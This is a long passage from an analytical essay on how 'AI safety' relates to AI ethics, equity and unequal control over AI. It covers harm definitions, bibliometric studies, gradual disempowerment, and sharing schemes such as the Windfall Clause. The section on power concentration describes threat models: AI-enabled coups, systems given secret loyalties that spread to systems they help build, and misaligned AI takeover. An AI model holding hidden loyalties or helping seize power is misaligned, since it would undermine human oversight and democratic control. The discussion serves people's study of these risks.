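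This comparison favours the Safe Scenario by design, because its members rank projects by the harm they would prevent. A real community would have to guess how much harm each project would prevent, and it could guess badly in a predictable direction. Suppose a city decided every year whether to spend its next pound on the fire brigade or on street lighting. After a few quiet years it might cut the brigade too far, because people easily undervalue protection against rare events. A protected budget for the brigade could then save more lives than an open competition for funds. Since a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to argue for preventing it, supporters of the narrow view can defend a protected remit for safety research in the same way.

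People also overlook harms to those who are unlike them, which would be a reason to protect work on discrimination. Whether it is better to set aside effort for particular problems or to rank all problems together depends on which mistakes researchers and funders are more likely to make. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't examine which mistakes are more likely.

### Would ranking on merit restore the narrow priorities?

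They do consider the worry that work on catastrophe would suffer in the Safe Scenario. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it won't prevent more, but they offer no calculation.

The ranking is hard to predict. Suppose one project would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by one in a hundred million, saving 50 lives on average. Another project would audit a hospital's triage software and almost certainly save 20. The first project ranks higher. But if it reduces the risk by only a tenth as much, it saves five lives on average, and the audit ranks higher. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so two people could honestly apply the Safety Conception and rank the projects in opposite orders.

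Someone who finds Shulman and Thornley's estimates convincing could therefore adopt the broad definition and spend nearly all her money as before. She would still have to compare the hospital audit with her other options instead of dismissing it as outside her field, and an excellent audit might beat her fiftieth-best project on preventing catastrophe. But anyone who hopes the new definition will move much money towards work on discrimination needs a separate argument that this work prevents more harm.

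Ranking projects by the total harm they prevent also neglects equity. Two audits that each save 20 lives rank equally, even if one saves patients whom the hospital has always treated worst. Putting the worst-off first requires giving extra weight to their lives or losses, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't say whether merit includes such a weight.

Although the Safety Conception includes much work on discrimination, they place some of the ethics community's concerns outside AI safety. One is whether those with power over AI hold it legitimately. Another is justice for people AI has already harmed, since compensating them doesn't in itself prevent further harm. They add that researchers still dispute whether anyone can measure fairness, which affects whether all fairness research can count as harm reduction.

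### Is missing a benefit a harm?

Access is harder to count as a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from AI safety research that aims to promote human flourishing, such as work on new forms of political representation. Helping a farmer use AI in her own language looks similar, because it benefits her. Whether her lack of AI is a harm depends on what one compares her situation with.

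Someone whose language AI doesn't support may be no worse off than if AI had never existed, in which case AI hasn't harmed her. She is clearly worse off than if developers had supported her language, but that comparison makes too many things harmful, because a baker who delivers to one street would then be harming everyone on the next.

A more plausible standard for harm is what she is entitled to. Suppose she pays taxes towards a farming advice service, and the state offers it only through a chatbot that can't understand her. The state is then withholding something it owes her, which most people would call a harm.

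She may even be worse off than she would be in a world without AI. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), on language models that adapt to each user, notes that the effect of unequal access depends partly on which services the models replace. If the advice service paid for the chatbot by dismissing an employee who spoke her language, AI has left her worse off than before.

Researchers who catalogue AI harms often include missed benefits. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) has an entry for people who can't benefit because they lack hardware, an internet connection or skills. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) uses the term "opportunity loss" for unequal access to the information and resources people need to participate equitably in society. One example is advertisers withholding housing by targeting ads by race. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*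 (2025) counts it as a harm when a social group benefits less from a model because the model works worse for them.

The same reasoning can apply to inequality between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed the gap in AI research and development among its risks. The United States produced 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023, and the report warned that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign developers.

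These catalogues are some evidence for treating access as a safety matter, especially as Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the first two as examples of research on harm. But including access in a catalogue doesn't show that it belongs there. The 2021 entry says that the distribution of benefits deserves "ethical consideration", but so do many things that aren't harms. It also says that almost any breakthrough technology raises the issue. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) more carefully treats an unfair distribution of loans or jobs as a harm, but gives unequal model performance a separate name, "capability fairness", and says that it might lead to harms later.

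A more ambitious argument comes from alignment research. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe a result by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose a person cares about several things, but a system optimises only some of them. Under fairly mild assumptions, the system will eventually make her arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices the things it ignores to gain more of those it optimises. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the person with many people who each care about something different. The mathematics stays the same, and implies that people whom the system ignores end up actively worse off.

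For example, suppose two farmers share 100 units of water, and each farmer's harvest is the square root of her water, so every extra unit helps a little less. They start with 50 units each and harvest about 7.1 each. An AI system that counts both harvests keeps this division, because it gives the largest total. A system that counts only one farmer's harvest gives her all the water, which raises her harvest to 10 and reduces the other farmer's to zero. The second farmer has lost the harvest she had before the system arrived, as well as missing the benefits of AI.

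People at the workshop questioned how well the result applies to real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If the second farmer's crops protected the first farmer's soil from erosion, the system would have a reason to keep watering those crops. The argument also applies only when the system controls something that the excluded person depends on, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that simply can't write Kazakh.

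*Astra* (2026), which proposes a list of AI risks that includes caste bias in India, counts a risk as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. Caste bias passes this test because better training data might reduce it. Some barriers to access also pass, since a new version could learn the farmer's language, but others don't, since no new version could put a mobile phone mast near her village. The test is useful for deciding what an AI developer could fix, but it can't show that something is a harm. If every shortcoming of a product counted as a harm, nearly every improvement would be safety work.

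The most defensible view is that missing out is a harm when AI takes away something people had or were owed. On this view, part of the work on access belongs in AI safety, and the rest belongs in fields such as economic development, where it may be just as valuable.

The Safety Conception is also awkward here because it classifies projects by their aims. Improving a model's Kazakh counts as safety research if the team wants to prevent dangerous medical answers, but not if it does the same work to help farmers prosper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise the Catastrophic Conception for treating similar experiments differently because of how researchers present them, but their own definition can do the same.

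### Whose harm counts

Even if people agreed on how to define harm, they would still have to settle who decides which harms matter. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science*, raised this question. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. At the time, large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products, and Britain had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI systems together with the people, incentives and institutions around them. They counted risks to human rights, social justice and democracy as safety risks.

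Supporters of this view argue that someone who has studied how welfare offices use software may foresee failures that a machine-learning researcher would miss. They also question technologists' authority. According to a 2023 article in The Conversation, technologists shouldn't decide which risks and values count, because that is a matter for public debate and democratic institutions.

There is some evidence that consulting more people changes the rules chosen for a model. Valenzuela and Harding describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. The public's rules differed significantly from the ones Anthropic's researchers had written. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and was slightly less biased.

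The improvement was small. The project consulted only Americans and kept only rules with enough agreement, which may favour majorities. At the same workshop, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that decisions about AI safety must include people in the Global South. In the discussion that followed, participants noted that some communities might need a say before they have access to the technology, so consulting current users isn't enough.

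Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure whose harms researchers study. They started from Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he represented humanity. They suspected that AI safety is defined in a similar way, so that harm to Black people counts only as bias while harm to some other people counts as catastrophe. They specified in advance which results would contradict this hypothesis.

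The study draws on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers by main focus, and a second round of coding confirmed 2,182 as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics.

| Measure | AI safety | AI ethics |
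|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstracts that mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Papers that use audits as evidence | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety papers had been only 0.5% of the total in 2020. The number of ethics papers also grew, but the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. That share fell to 4.2% in 2025 when counting only the machine-learning and language conferences. This trend alone can't show whether safety research took attention from ethics.

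Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Six of these mentioned it only as a dataset attribute, and none of the eight named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Several others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English, but these papers too presented the harm as an ethics problem.

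Silva and Oduro warn that their definitions partly produce these results. They used a narrow definition of safety, based on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety policies. Their rules classified most research on social bias as ethics. The researchers call the finding that race research falls under ethics "partly true by construction" and don't rest their argument on it.

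The caveat applies more widely than the study suggests. The study treats the number of safety papers that mention race as independent of its categories, but the sorting had already removed most papers on social bias from the safety group. The comparison of 11% with 78% has a similar problem. The study defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so we should expect many ethics papers to mention such harms. But a safety paper about preventing a catastrophe didn't count as mentioning harm to people unless it named some other social harm.

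The results depend heavily on the definition used. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, using a broader definition. Only 27% of the papers they called safety also fell into Silva and Oduro's safety category, while 81% of their ethics papers matched. Silva and Oduro's study also omits workshops, preprints and company reports, which contain much of the research on AI safety.

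The language that researchers use is better evidence, because Silva and Oduro coded it separately from the categories. It supports their claim that researchers rarely describe racial harm as a safety problem, but it doesn't establish their explanation, that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed. Most safety papers deal with interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, and 37% describe no harm at all. An abstract about the inner workings of a neural network is unlikely to mention any group of people.

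Papers on catastrophe were almost as rare. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that much technical safety research isn't tied to any particular kind of harm. It is also evidence against the idea that the field consists of hundreds of researchers studying extinction while ignoring racism.

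Silva and Oduro have a stronger case against the companies' safety policies. These policies set thresholds at which a company must act, usually for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, however widespread, but Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Nvidia's policy covers unlawful discrimination "at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it. Companies could therefore treat discrimination as a safety matter and keep their other thresholds.

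### Has "safety" stretched too far?

Critics of the broad view often say that it stretches the word "safety" beyond its proper meaning. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) agree that the word has stretched, but in more than one direction. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who studied how ideas about harm expand. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children. The term later spread sideways to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and downwards to milder acts, such as unintentional ones.

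Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind industrial safety standards. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has expanded beyond this meaning to include other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice (biased hiring, for example) and existential risk, as well as milder effects on people's mood and wellbeing.

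The argument is therefore inconvenient for both sides. Someone who says that bias isn't a "real" safety problem has to explain why a hypothetical superintelligence is one. The table shows how each definition applies to a few examples.

| Example | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Traditional safety science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health algorithm refers too few Black patients for treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
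| A hiring tool rejects women unfairly | Yes | No | No |
| A future AI helps someone to start a deadly pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A future AI takes control for ever but injures nobody | Yes | Yes | No |
| No AI works in a farmer's language | Only if she loses something she had or was owed | No | No |

The examples suggest that Fearnley and Habli overstate the case when they treat existential risk as a new kind of harm. Extinction, however speculative, would be the largest possible harm to human health. Their point applies better to the loss of human agency, which they also mention. Some discrimination has also always fallen within the traditional meaning of safety, because it injures people.

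The history of a word can't settle how people should use it now, and Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. A broader meaning can make developers consider more kinds of harm and state which ones they have dealt with, but it can also leave the field with no clear task. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

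In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), the journalist Reed Albergotti compared the broad view to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers as well. He also warned that conservatives might come to regard AI safety as "woke AI". The comparison is a fair argument for dividing responsibilities between public bodies, but it is less persuasive for research, where a single method for finding errors may help with several kinds of harm.

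Some people who care most about equity also have doubts about the label "AI safety". *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) discusses a speech in which the American vice-president Kamala Harris included harms to individuals and vulnerable groups in AI safety. Many people applauded, but Chen observed that the speech still based policy on the idea of "safe AI". Silva and Oduro likewise don't want their findings used to argue for absorbing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms.

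There is reason to be cautious about treating discrimination as a safety problem. Safety engineers ask whether a risk is low enough to accept, whereas people who object to discrimination often appeal to rights. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool because of her race has a complaint even if the tool rarely makes mistakes.

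## The case that unequal control over AI is itself a long-run danger

Some people agree that preventing catastrophe should come first but deny that alignment is enough to prevent it. They accept the usual argument that fairness is worth little unless people keep control of AI, but add that people may not keep control unless enough of them share in it. If a few companies or officials directed very capable systems that did exactly what they wanted, everyone else could permanently lose their say in how society works. That could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

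### Many systems and many people

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch pointed out that alignment research usually deals with one AI system and the one person or organisation it serves. Critch, who later signed both the pause letter and the FAccT statement, thought progress on this problem alone would not be enough to prevent existential catastrophe.

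Suppose twenty companies fish the same sea, and each tells its perfectly aligned AI to increase its catch. The systems do as they are told and together catch all the fish, which none of the owners wanted. Making each system more obedient wouldn't have prevented this.

Critch scored ten research areas by how much he thought further work on them would help prevent existential catastrophe. He called the scores "entirely subjective", but their order is unusual for someone with his priorities. Six of the scores, each out of ten, are below.

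| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Teach a system what a person wants | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness | Keep a system reliable in new conditions | 1 | 3 |
| Fairness | Stop a system from making unfair decisions | 6 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Combine many people's preferences into a decision | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 |
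| Accountability | Make companies and systems answerable for what they do | 8 | 7 |

Critch gave preference learning a low score because progress on alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He gave fairness a good score because politicians rarely demand what engineers say is impossible. When researchers build a fair system, companies find it harder to dismiss a law that requires one, and Critch hoped the same would later be true of laws against more serious dangers.

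He expected companies to sell aligned AI widely, and thought that a society full of fast systems, each aligned with its own user, would become too complicated for people to monitor. This worried him more than the possibility that a few people would keep aligned AI to themselves. Wider access alone would make monitoring harder.

In a comment on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that governments and companies could use aligned AI too. The fishing companies need a quota and an inspector, and AI can help the inspector as much as the companies. He thought people should improve inadequate laws, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also defended ordinary alignment work, arguing that AI systems are less likely to do things nobody wants if developers can control what those systems are trying to do.

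Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't make a society healthier. He wanted systems whose workings outsiders could inspect and recognise as fair, because he thought distrust and competition between users would otherwise increase the risk. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, warned that demands for accountability can themselves be unjust, for example when an established company influences its regulator to keep competitors out.

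Christiano's reply is persuasive as long as governments and companies still have reasons to serve people. The next argument is that AI could remove many of those reasons.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* describes a longer report by Critch and the computer scientist David Krueger. It lists as a risk factor that AI systems could gain overwhelming economic power and people could no longer bid for the things they value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, explains how humans might lose influence in this way even if AI never rebels and its abilities never suddenly jump.

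The argument begins with the economy. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Businesses need customers with money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks, companies that keep employing people will lose business to those that don't. Requiring a person to check every decision would also become expensive. Students would stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers even more dependent on AI.

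If AI took over people's work, income would move from workers to whoever owns the AI. Wages might rise at first, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and collapse later, so workers could get little warning from their pay.

Governments also depend on people for taxes, administration and security. A state that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. Automated security forces would remove another check. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, especially one of their own people, and a government that knows this has to be careful.

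Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying, while workers have less money and can't usefully threaten to strike. AI-generated news and entertainment may also make it harder for people to agree on what is happening.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Such hardship can happen even as the economy grows. Suppose a family's income doubles while the economy and the price of land both grow twentyfold. The family can buy more of whatever AI makes cheaply, but only a tenth as much land as before.

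A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this would help, but they point out that it makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. The government could cut off people's income, and they could no longer put pressure on it by withholding taxes.

Oil states are an imperfect guide. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. Governments also attend closely to pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that there has never been a country where almost nobody's work is needed. The mechanism they propose is plausible, but their argument does little to show how likely the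 worst outcomes are.

This argument also depends less on timing than the standard case for alignment does. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions will adopt AI slowly is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover. It is a weaker reason to doubt a process that could take decades, although people would have longer to notice and respond.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses a different gradual scenario to connect social harms with existential risk. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

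She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have failed to introduce an adequate basic income, partly because companies resisted the taxes, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Fake news and surveillance have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

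In this story, inequality leaves society less able to recover from the attack. Kasirzadeh concludes that safety researchers should give equal attention to how social risks combine into existential ones. She proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, together with a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share warnings.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can travel quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. The possibility of both kinds of catastrophe also doesn't justify giving them *equal* attention. That would depend on how likely each is and how much researchers could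 do about it, which the imagined story can't establish.

The argument also doesn't apply to every social harm. Kasirzadeh says that some have no existential implications. A biased hiring tool might contribute to a wider loss of trust, but a much simpler reason to stop it is that it treats job applicants unfairly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both gradual accounts, observes that they both assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give people time to repair the damage from one disruption before the next. But the two accounts would be wrong under different conditions. Kasirzadeh's society collapses because its institutions stop working, whereas people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could lose their influence while the economy grows and public services improve.

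### Power in a few hands

People could also use AI to take power deliberately. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar ranks this among the world's most pressing problems and reports that only a few dozen people work on it.

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Someone planning a coup has needed soldiers and officials to take part, or at least to stand aside. A small group with a large AI workforce might need almost no one else's consent.

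Hadshar describes several ways AI could enable a coup. A government might train military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. A company might give a system a secret loyalty, which the system could pass on to others it helps build. An attacker might hack many military systems at once. Better alignment doesn't automatically prevent such a coup and could even help it, because a perfectly obedient system would follow a president's order to overthrow the constitution.

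Seizing one government is still far from controlling the world, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Competition may also keep power spread out if rival companies catch up and sell capable models cheaply. The timing is very uncertain too. In one survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but the equivalent date for automating all occupations was 2116.

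Work on this danger overlaps with alignment. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 analysis that Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, one participant argued that a human coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup and couldn't easily use people to control it. An audit for hidden goals could therefore protect against both a disloyal system and one secretly loyal to its maker.

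Even so, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because little is known about what would help and a badly executed plan could backfire. Publishing powerful models openly, for example, might weaken a monopoly but also help people who want to misuse them.

### What people would do with aligned AI

Even if alignment works and nobody seizes power, people will still have to decide what they want AI to do. One pessimistic argument is based on how they spend money now. A typical American household spent about 3% of its money on gifts and charity in 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If aligned AI makes its owners much richer, they will probably spend most of the new wealth on themselves and their families too. Companies would have little reason to resist this, since few customers would pay for an assistant that worked for humanity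 in general.

Anyone without money to spend would depend on the generosity of AI owners. Our treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent, because many people who dislike animal suffering still eat meat. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, their owners would similarly be tempted to allow it.

A common reply is that very rich people would run out of selfish things to buy and leave most resources for moral purposes. Perhaps they would, but people today are far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share. Others think moral mistakes and failures to cooperate are greater dangers than selfishness. Selfish spending also needn't be bad, because a world where everyone is rich and spends the money on themselves could be very good. It is more worrying if only a few people own the AI.

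Enough economic growth might solve even that problem, because AI's owners could then end poverty by giving away a small share of their income. Suppose AI makes the world economy ten times as large, and its owners receive 99% of all income and give away 3% of their share. Everyone else would have about 0.4 times today's world income in total, so on average they would be much poorer than people are now. If the economy became a hundred times as large, the same arrangement would give them about four times today's world income.

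Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed a similar hope in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), arguing that AI would make most goods much cheaper by doing the work needed to produce them. But cheap labour doesn't create more land, so some necessities could still become unaffordable. If people relied on gifts from AI's owners, the owners would also keep control, so people could live well for years and still have no way to object if the owners changed their minds.

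### Which kinds of equity this supports

If unequal control over AI is the danger, that is a reason to support most efforts to spread control, such as effective courts, competition between AI companies, and public oversight of military AI. It is also a reason for some redistribution of income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which people lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford basic needs, and it treats meeting those needs as part of managing the risk. But the argument gives no reason to equalise incomes once everyone has enough to live on and to defend their interests.

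Access to AI tools matters here only if it gives people bargaining power. Suppose a merchant offers a farmer $100 a tonne for grain. She learns from an AI adviser in her own language that a mill in the next city pays $140 and that transport costs $15. She can now refuse anything below $125, and the merchant will have to match that price or lose the sale.

If the merchant is the only buyer, the adviser can tell the farmer that the price is unfair, but she will still have to accept it. If the merchant owns the adviser, it might never mention the mill. If automated farms can later supply grain for $60, the merchant no longer needs hers, however good her adviser is. Access therefore helps when she has another buyer, can trust the adviser, and has something that others still need.

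Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that last condition. Better access would therefore do little to protect people once their work has lost its value, but it may help before then, while workers and voters can still press for lasting protections. Access has similar limits in politics. A model that explains a new law to Kazakh speakers in their own language can help them challenge it, but 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

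Much worthwhile work on access, such as improving medical answers in Mongolian, has nothing to do with bargaining power. Researchers can justify that work by its benefits to patients' health, and presenting it as protection against disempowerment would weaken their case.

### Schemes for sharing the gains

The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues described in 2020. AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits that were extraordinarily large as a share of world output. The promise costs little now because a company that makes it will probably never earn that much, and no company today has profits equal to even 1% of world output.

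Suppose a company promises 20% of its profits above 1% of world output, and its profits reach 3% of world output. It would owe 0.4% of world output, which would be $440 billion a year if world output were $110 trillion, or about $55 for each of eight billion people. That could pay for a great deal of health care in poor countries, but it couldn't replace wages. The promise would also have to bind a company that had become rich enough to fight it in court for years or lobby to change the law.

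In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed giving people ownership as well as cash. Large American companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their value, payable in shares. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and a national fund would distribute the proceeds of both taxes to adults. In 2024 he suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate.

Shares are harder to take away than a gift, but they don't guarantee influence. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Kulveit and colleagues mention, points out that England's landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A right to computing power has a more immediate weakness, because whoever runs the data centre can switch the computers off.

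Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on income from AI, partly to pay for keeping people involved in important work. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates that could represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for humans to follow. They regard limits on AI's influence mainly as stopgaps. Countries that adopt such limits may grow more slowly than countries that don't, so the limits could fail without international agreement.

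All the schemes need the cooperation of people who would lose from them, which is a reason to act early. Companies and governments may agree to share power while they still depend on workers and voters and none of them knows who will end up in control.

### Is equity only a means to safety?

An egalitarian might object that this position values fairness only when it prevents something worse. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly decline to judge whether present institutions are just. If a cheaper but less fair safeguard worked equally well, someone who cared only about safety would have no reason to prefer the fairer one.

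The objection weakens the argument about income more than the argument about control. If a small group controlled AI forever but reliably gave everyone else a long and comfortable life, Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. Hadshar likewise calls today's concentration of wealth and power "a problem in its own right".

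Their judgement is close to that of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another. On her view, living at the mercy of others is a wrong even if they are kind. Someone who accepts this can object to the unchecked power of AI's owners without predicting that they will become cruel or careless.

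Neither the safety argument nor Anderson's gives much reason to reduce income gaps that don't let some people dominate others. Suppose that people in one country are ten times richer than people in another, but everyone has a secure vote, a legal share in the profits from AI and enough to live on, so nobody can dominate anyone else. An egalitarian who still wants to reduce the gap would have to argue that it is unfair in itself, for example on the grounds that nobody deserves to be poorer because of where they were born.

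## The case for separate specialists who cooperate

Someone can accept the arguments for alignment, for reducing discrimination and for spreading control over AI, and still want different people to do each kind of work. Häggström sees AI ethics and AI safety roughly this way, as a division of labour between researchers who all want AI to benefit society. Others think the problems are too closely connected to divide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, want ethics and safety teams to merge.

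### Comparative advantage

The usual economic argument for dividing work relies on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if she gives up less of other work to do it than someone else would, even if she isn't the best at it.

Suppose that in a month Ana can build four alignment tests or make four improvements to a model's Kazakh, while Ben can build one test or make three improvements. Ana is better at both jobs, but she gives up one test for each improvement she makes, while Ben gives up only a third of a test. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in language work.

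| How they spend the year | Alignment tests | Language improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Both divide their time equally | 30 | 42 |
| Ben does only language work, and Ana joins him for two months | 40 | 44 |

Specialising produces more tests and more language improvements. Ana's two months of language work matter because if she built tests all year, the pair would finish 48 tests but only 36 improvements.

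Specializing helps because Ana and Ben face different trade-offs. If Ben could build three tests or make three improvements a month, either of them would give up one test for each improvement, and it wouldn't matter who did what. Somebody also has to do the less attractive job. If Ana and Ben both chose alignment because it paid better, they would build 60 tests and the model's Kazakh wouldn't improve.

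The example also assumes that both kinds of work are worth doing, which some people in the dispute deny. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay that tries to reconcile the two communities, suggests that their main real disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who sees almost no chance of this will think an alignment researcher is a talented person wasting her time, rather than a colleague with different skills.

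### When the problems are connected

Dividing the work can leave gaps. If Ana checks whether a model refuses an English request to explain how to make a poison, and Ben checks whether the model's Kazakh answers are accurate, neither checks whether it refuses the same request in Kazakh.

They can find such gaps without giving up specialising. If each spent half a month a year looking for them, they would still produce 38 tests and 42.5 improvements, which is slightly more language work and many more tests than when they divided their time equally. The best argument for specialists who cooperate is that a little time spent on coordination can preserve most of the gain from specialising.

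Coordination is harder when a solution to one problem makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that training a model to be both robust (it withstands tampering) and private (it doesn't reveal individuals' data) is harder than achieving either alone. If a robustness specialist finished her work and then handed the model to a privacy specialist, he might have to undo some of it.

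Problems can also have the same cause. If a company allows only two weeks for testing, Ana may miss cheating and Ben may miss dangerous medical answers. A law requiring a longer testing period would help with both, whereas building more tests won't help if nobody has time to run them. Some campaigners think nearly all harms from AI happen because a few companies can make risky decisions without answering to anyone else. They conclude that the two communities should oppose those companies together.

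The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper adds that work on present problems can teach people how to prevent catastrophe. A good recommender system has to distinguish what people want from what they click on, which is also a difficult problem in alignment. Laws that give people a remedy against discriminatory AI could later help keep dangerous systems off the market. This gives alignment researchers a good reason to study recommender systems, but little reason to do access work such as collecting Kazakh medical vocabulary.

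Casper was replying to Paul Christiano, who worried that companies would use alignment methods to make models extremely inoffensive, and that people frustrated by those models would turn against alignment itself. Casper agreed but thought safety researchers had provoked a much bigger backlash by neglecting present harms. He called this overwhelmingly clear, although the main evidence he gave was his own conversations with people who felt dismissed. One commenter argued instead that safety researchers should distance themselves from work on bias, because many of the engineers they hope to influence dislike such work.

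### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published from 2020 to 2025, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection.

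The study found that 83.1% of co-author links joined two people in the same community, a measure called homophily. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, this share would be about 50%, so the two communities do seem to work largely apart.

The exact figure is less reliable because it depends on how Roytburg and Miller sorted people. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Papers with keywords from only one list count as pure safety or pure ethics, and the rest count as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

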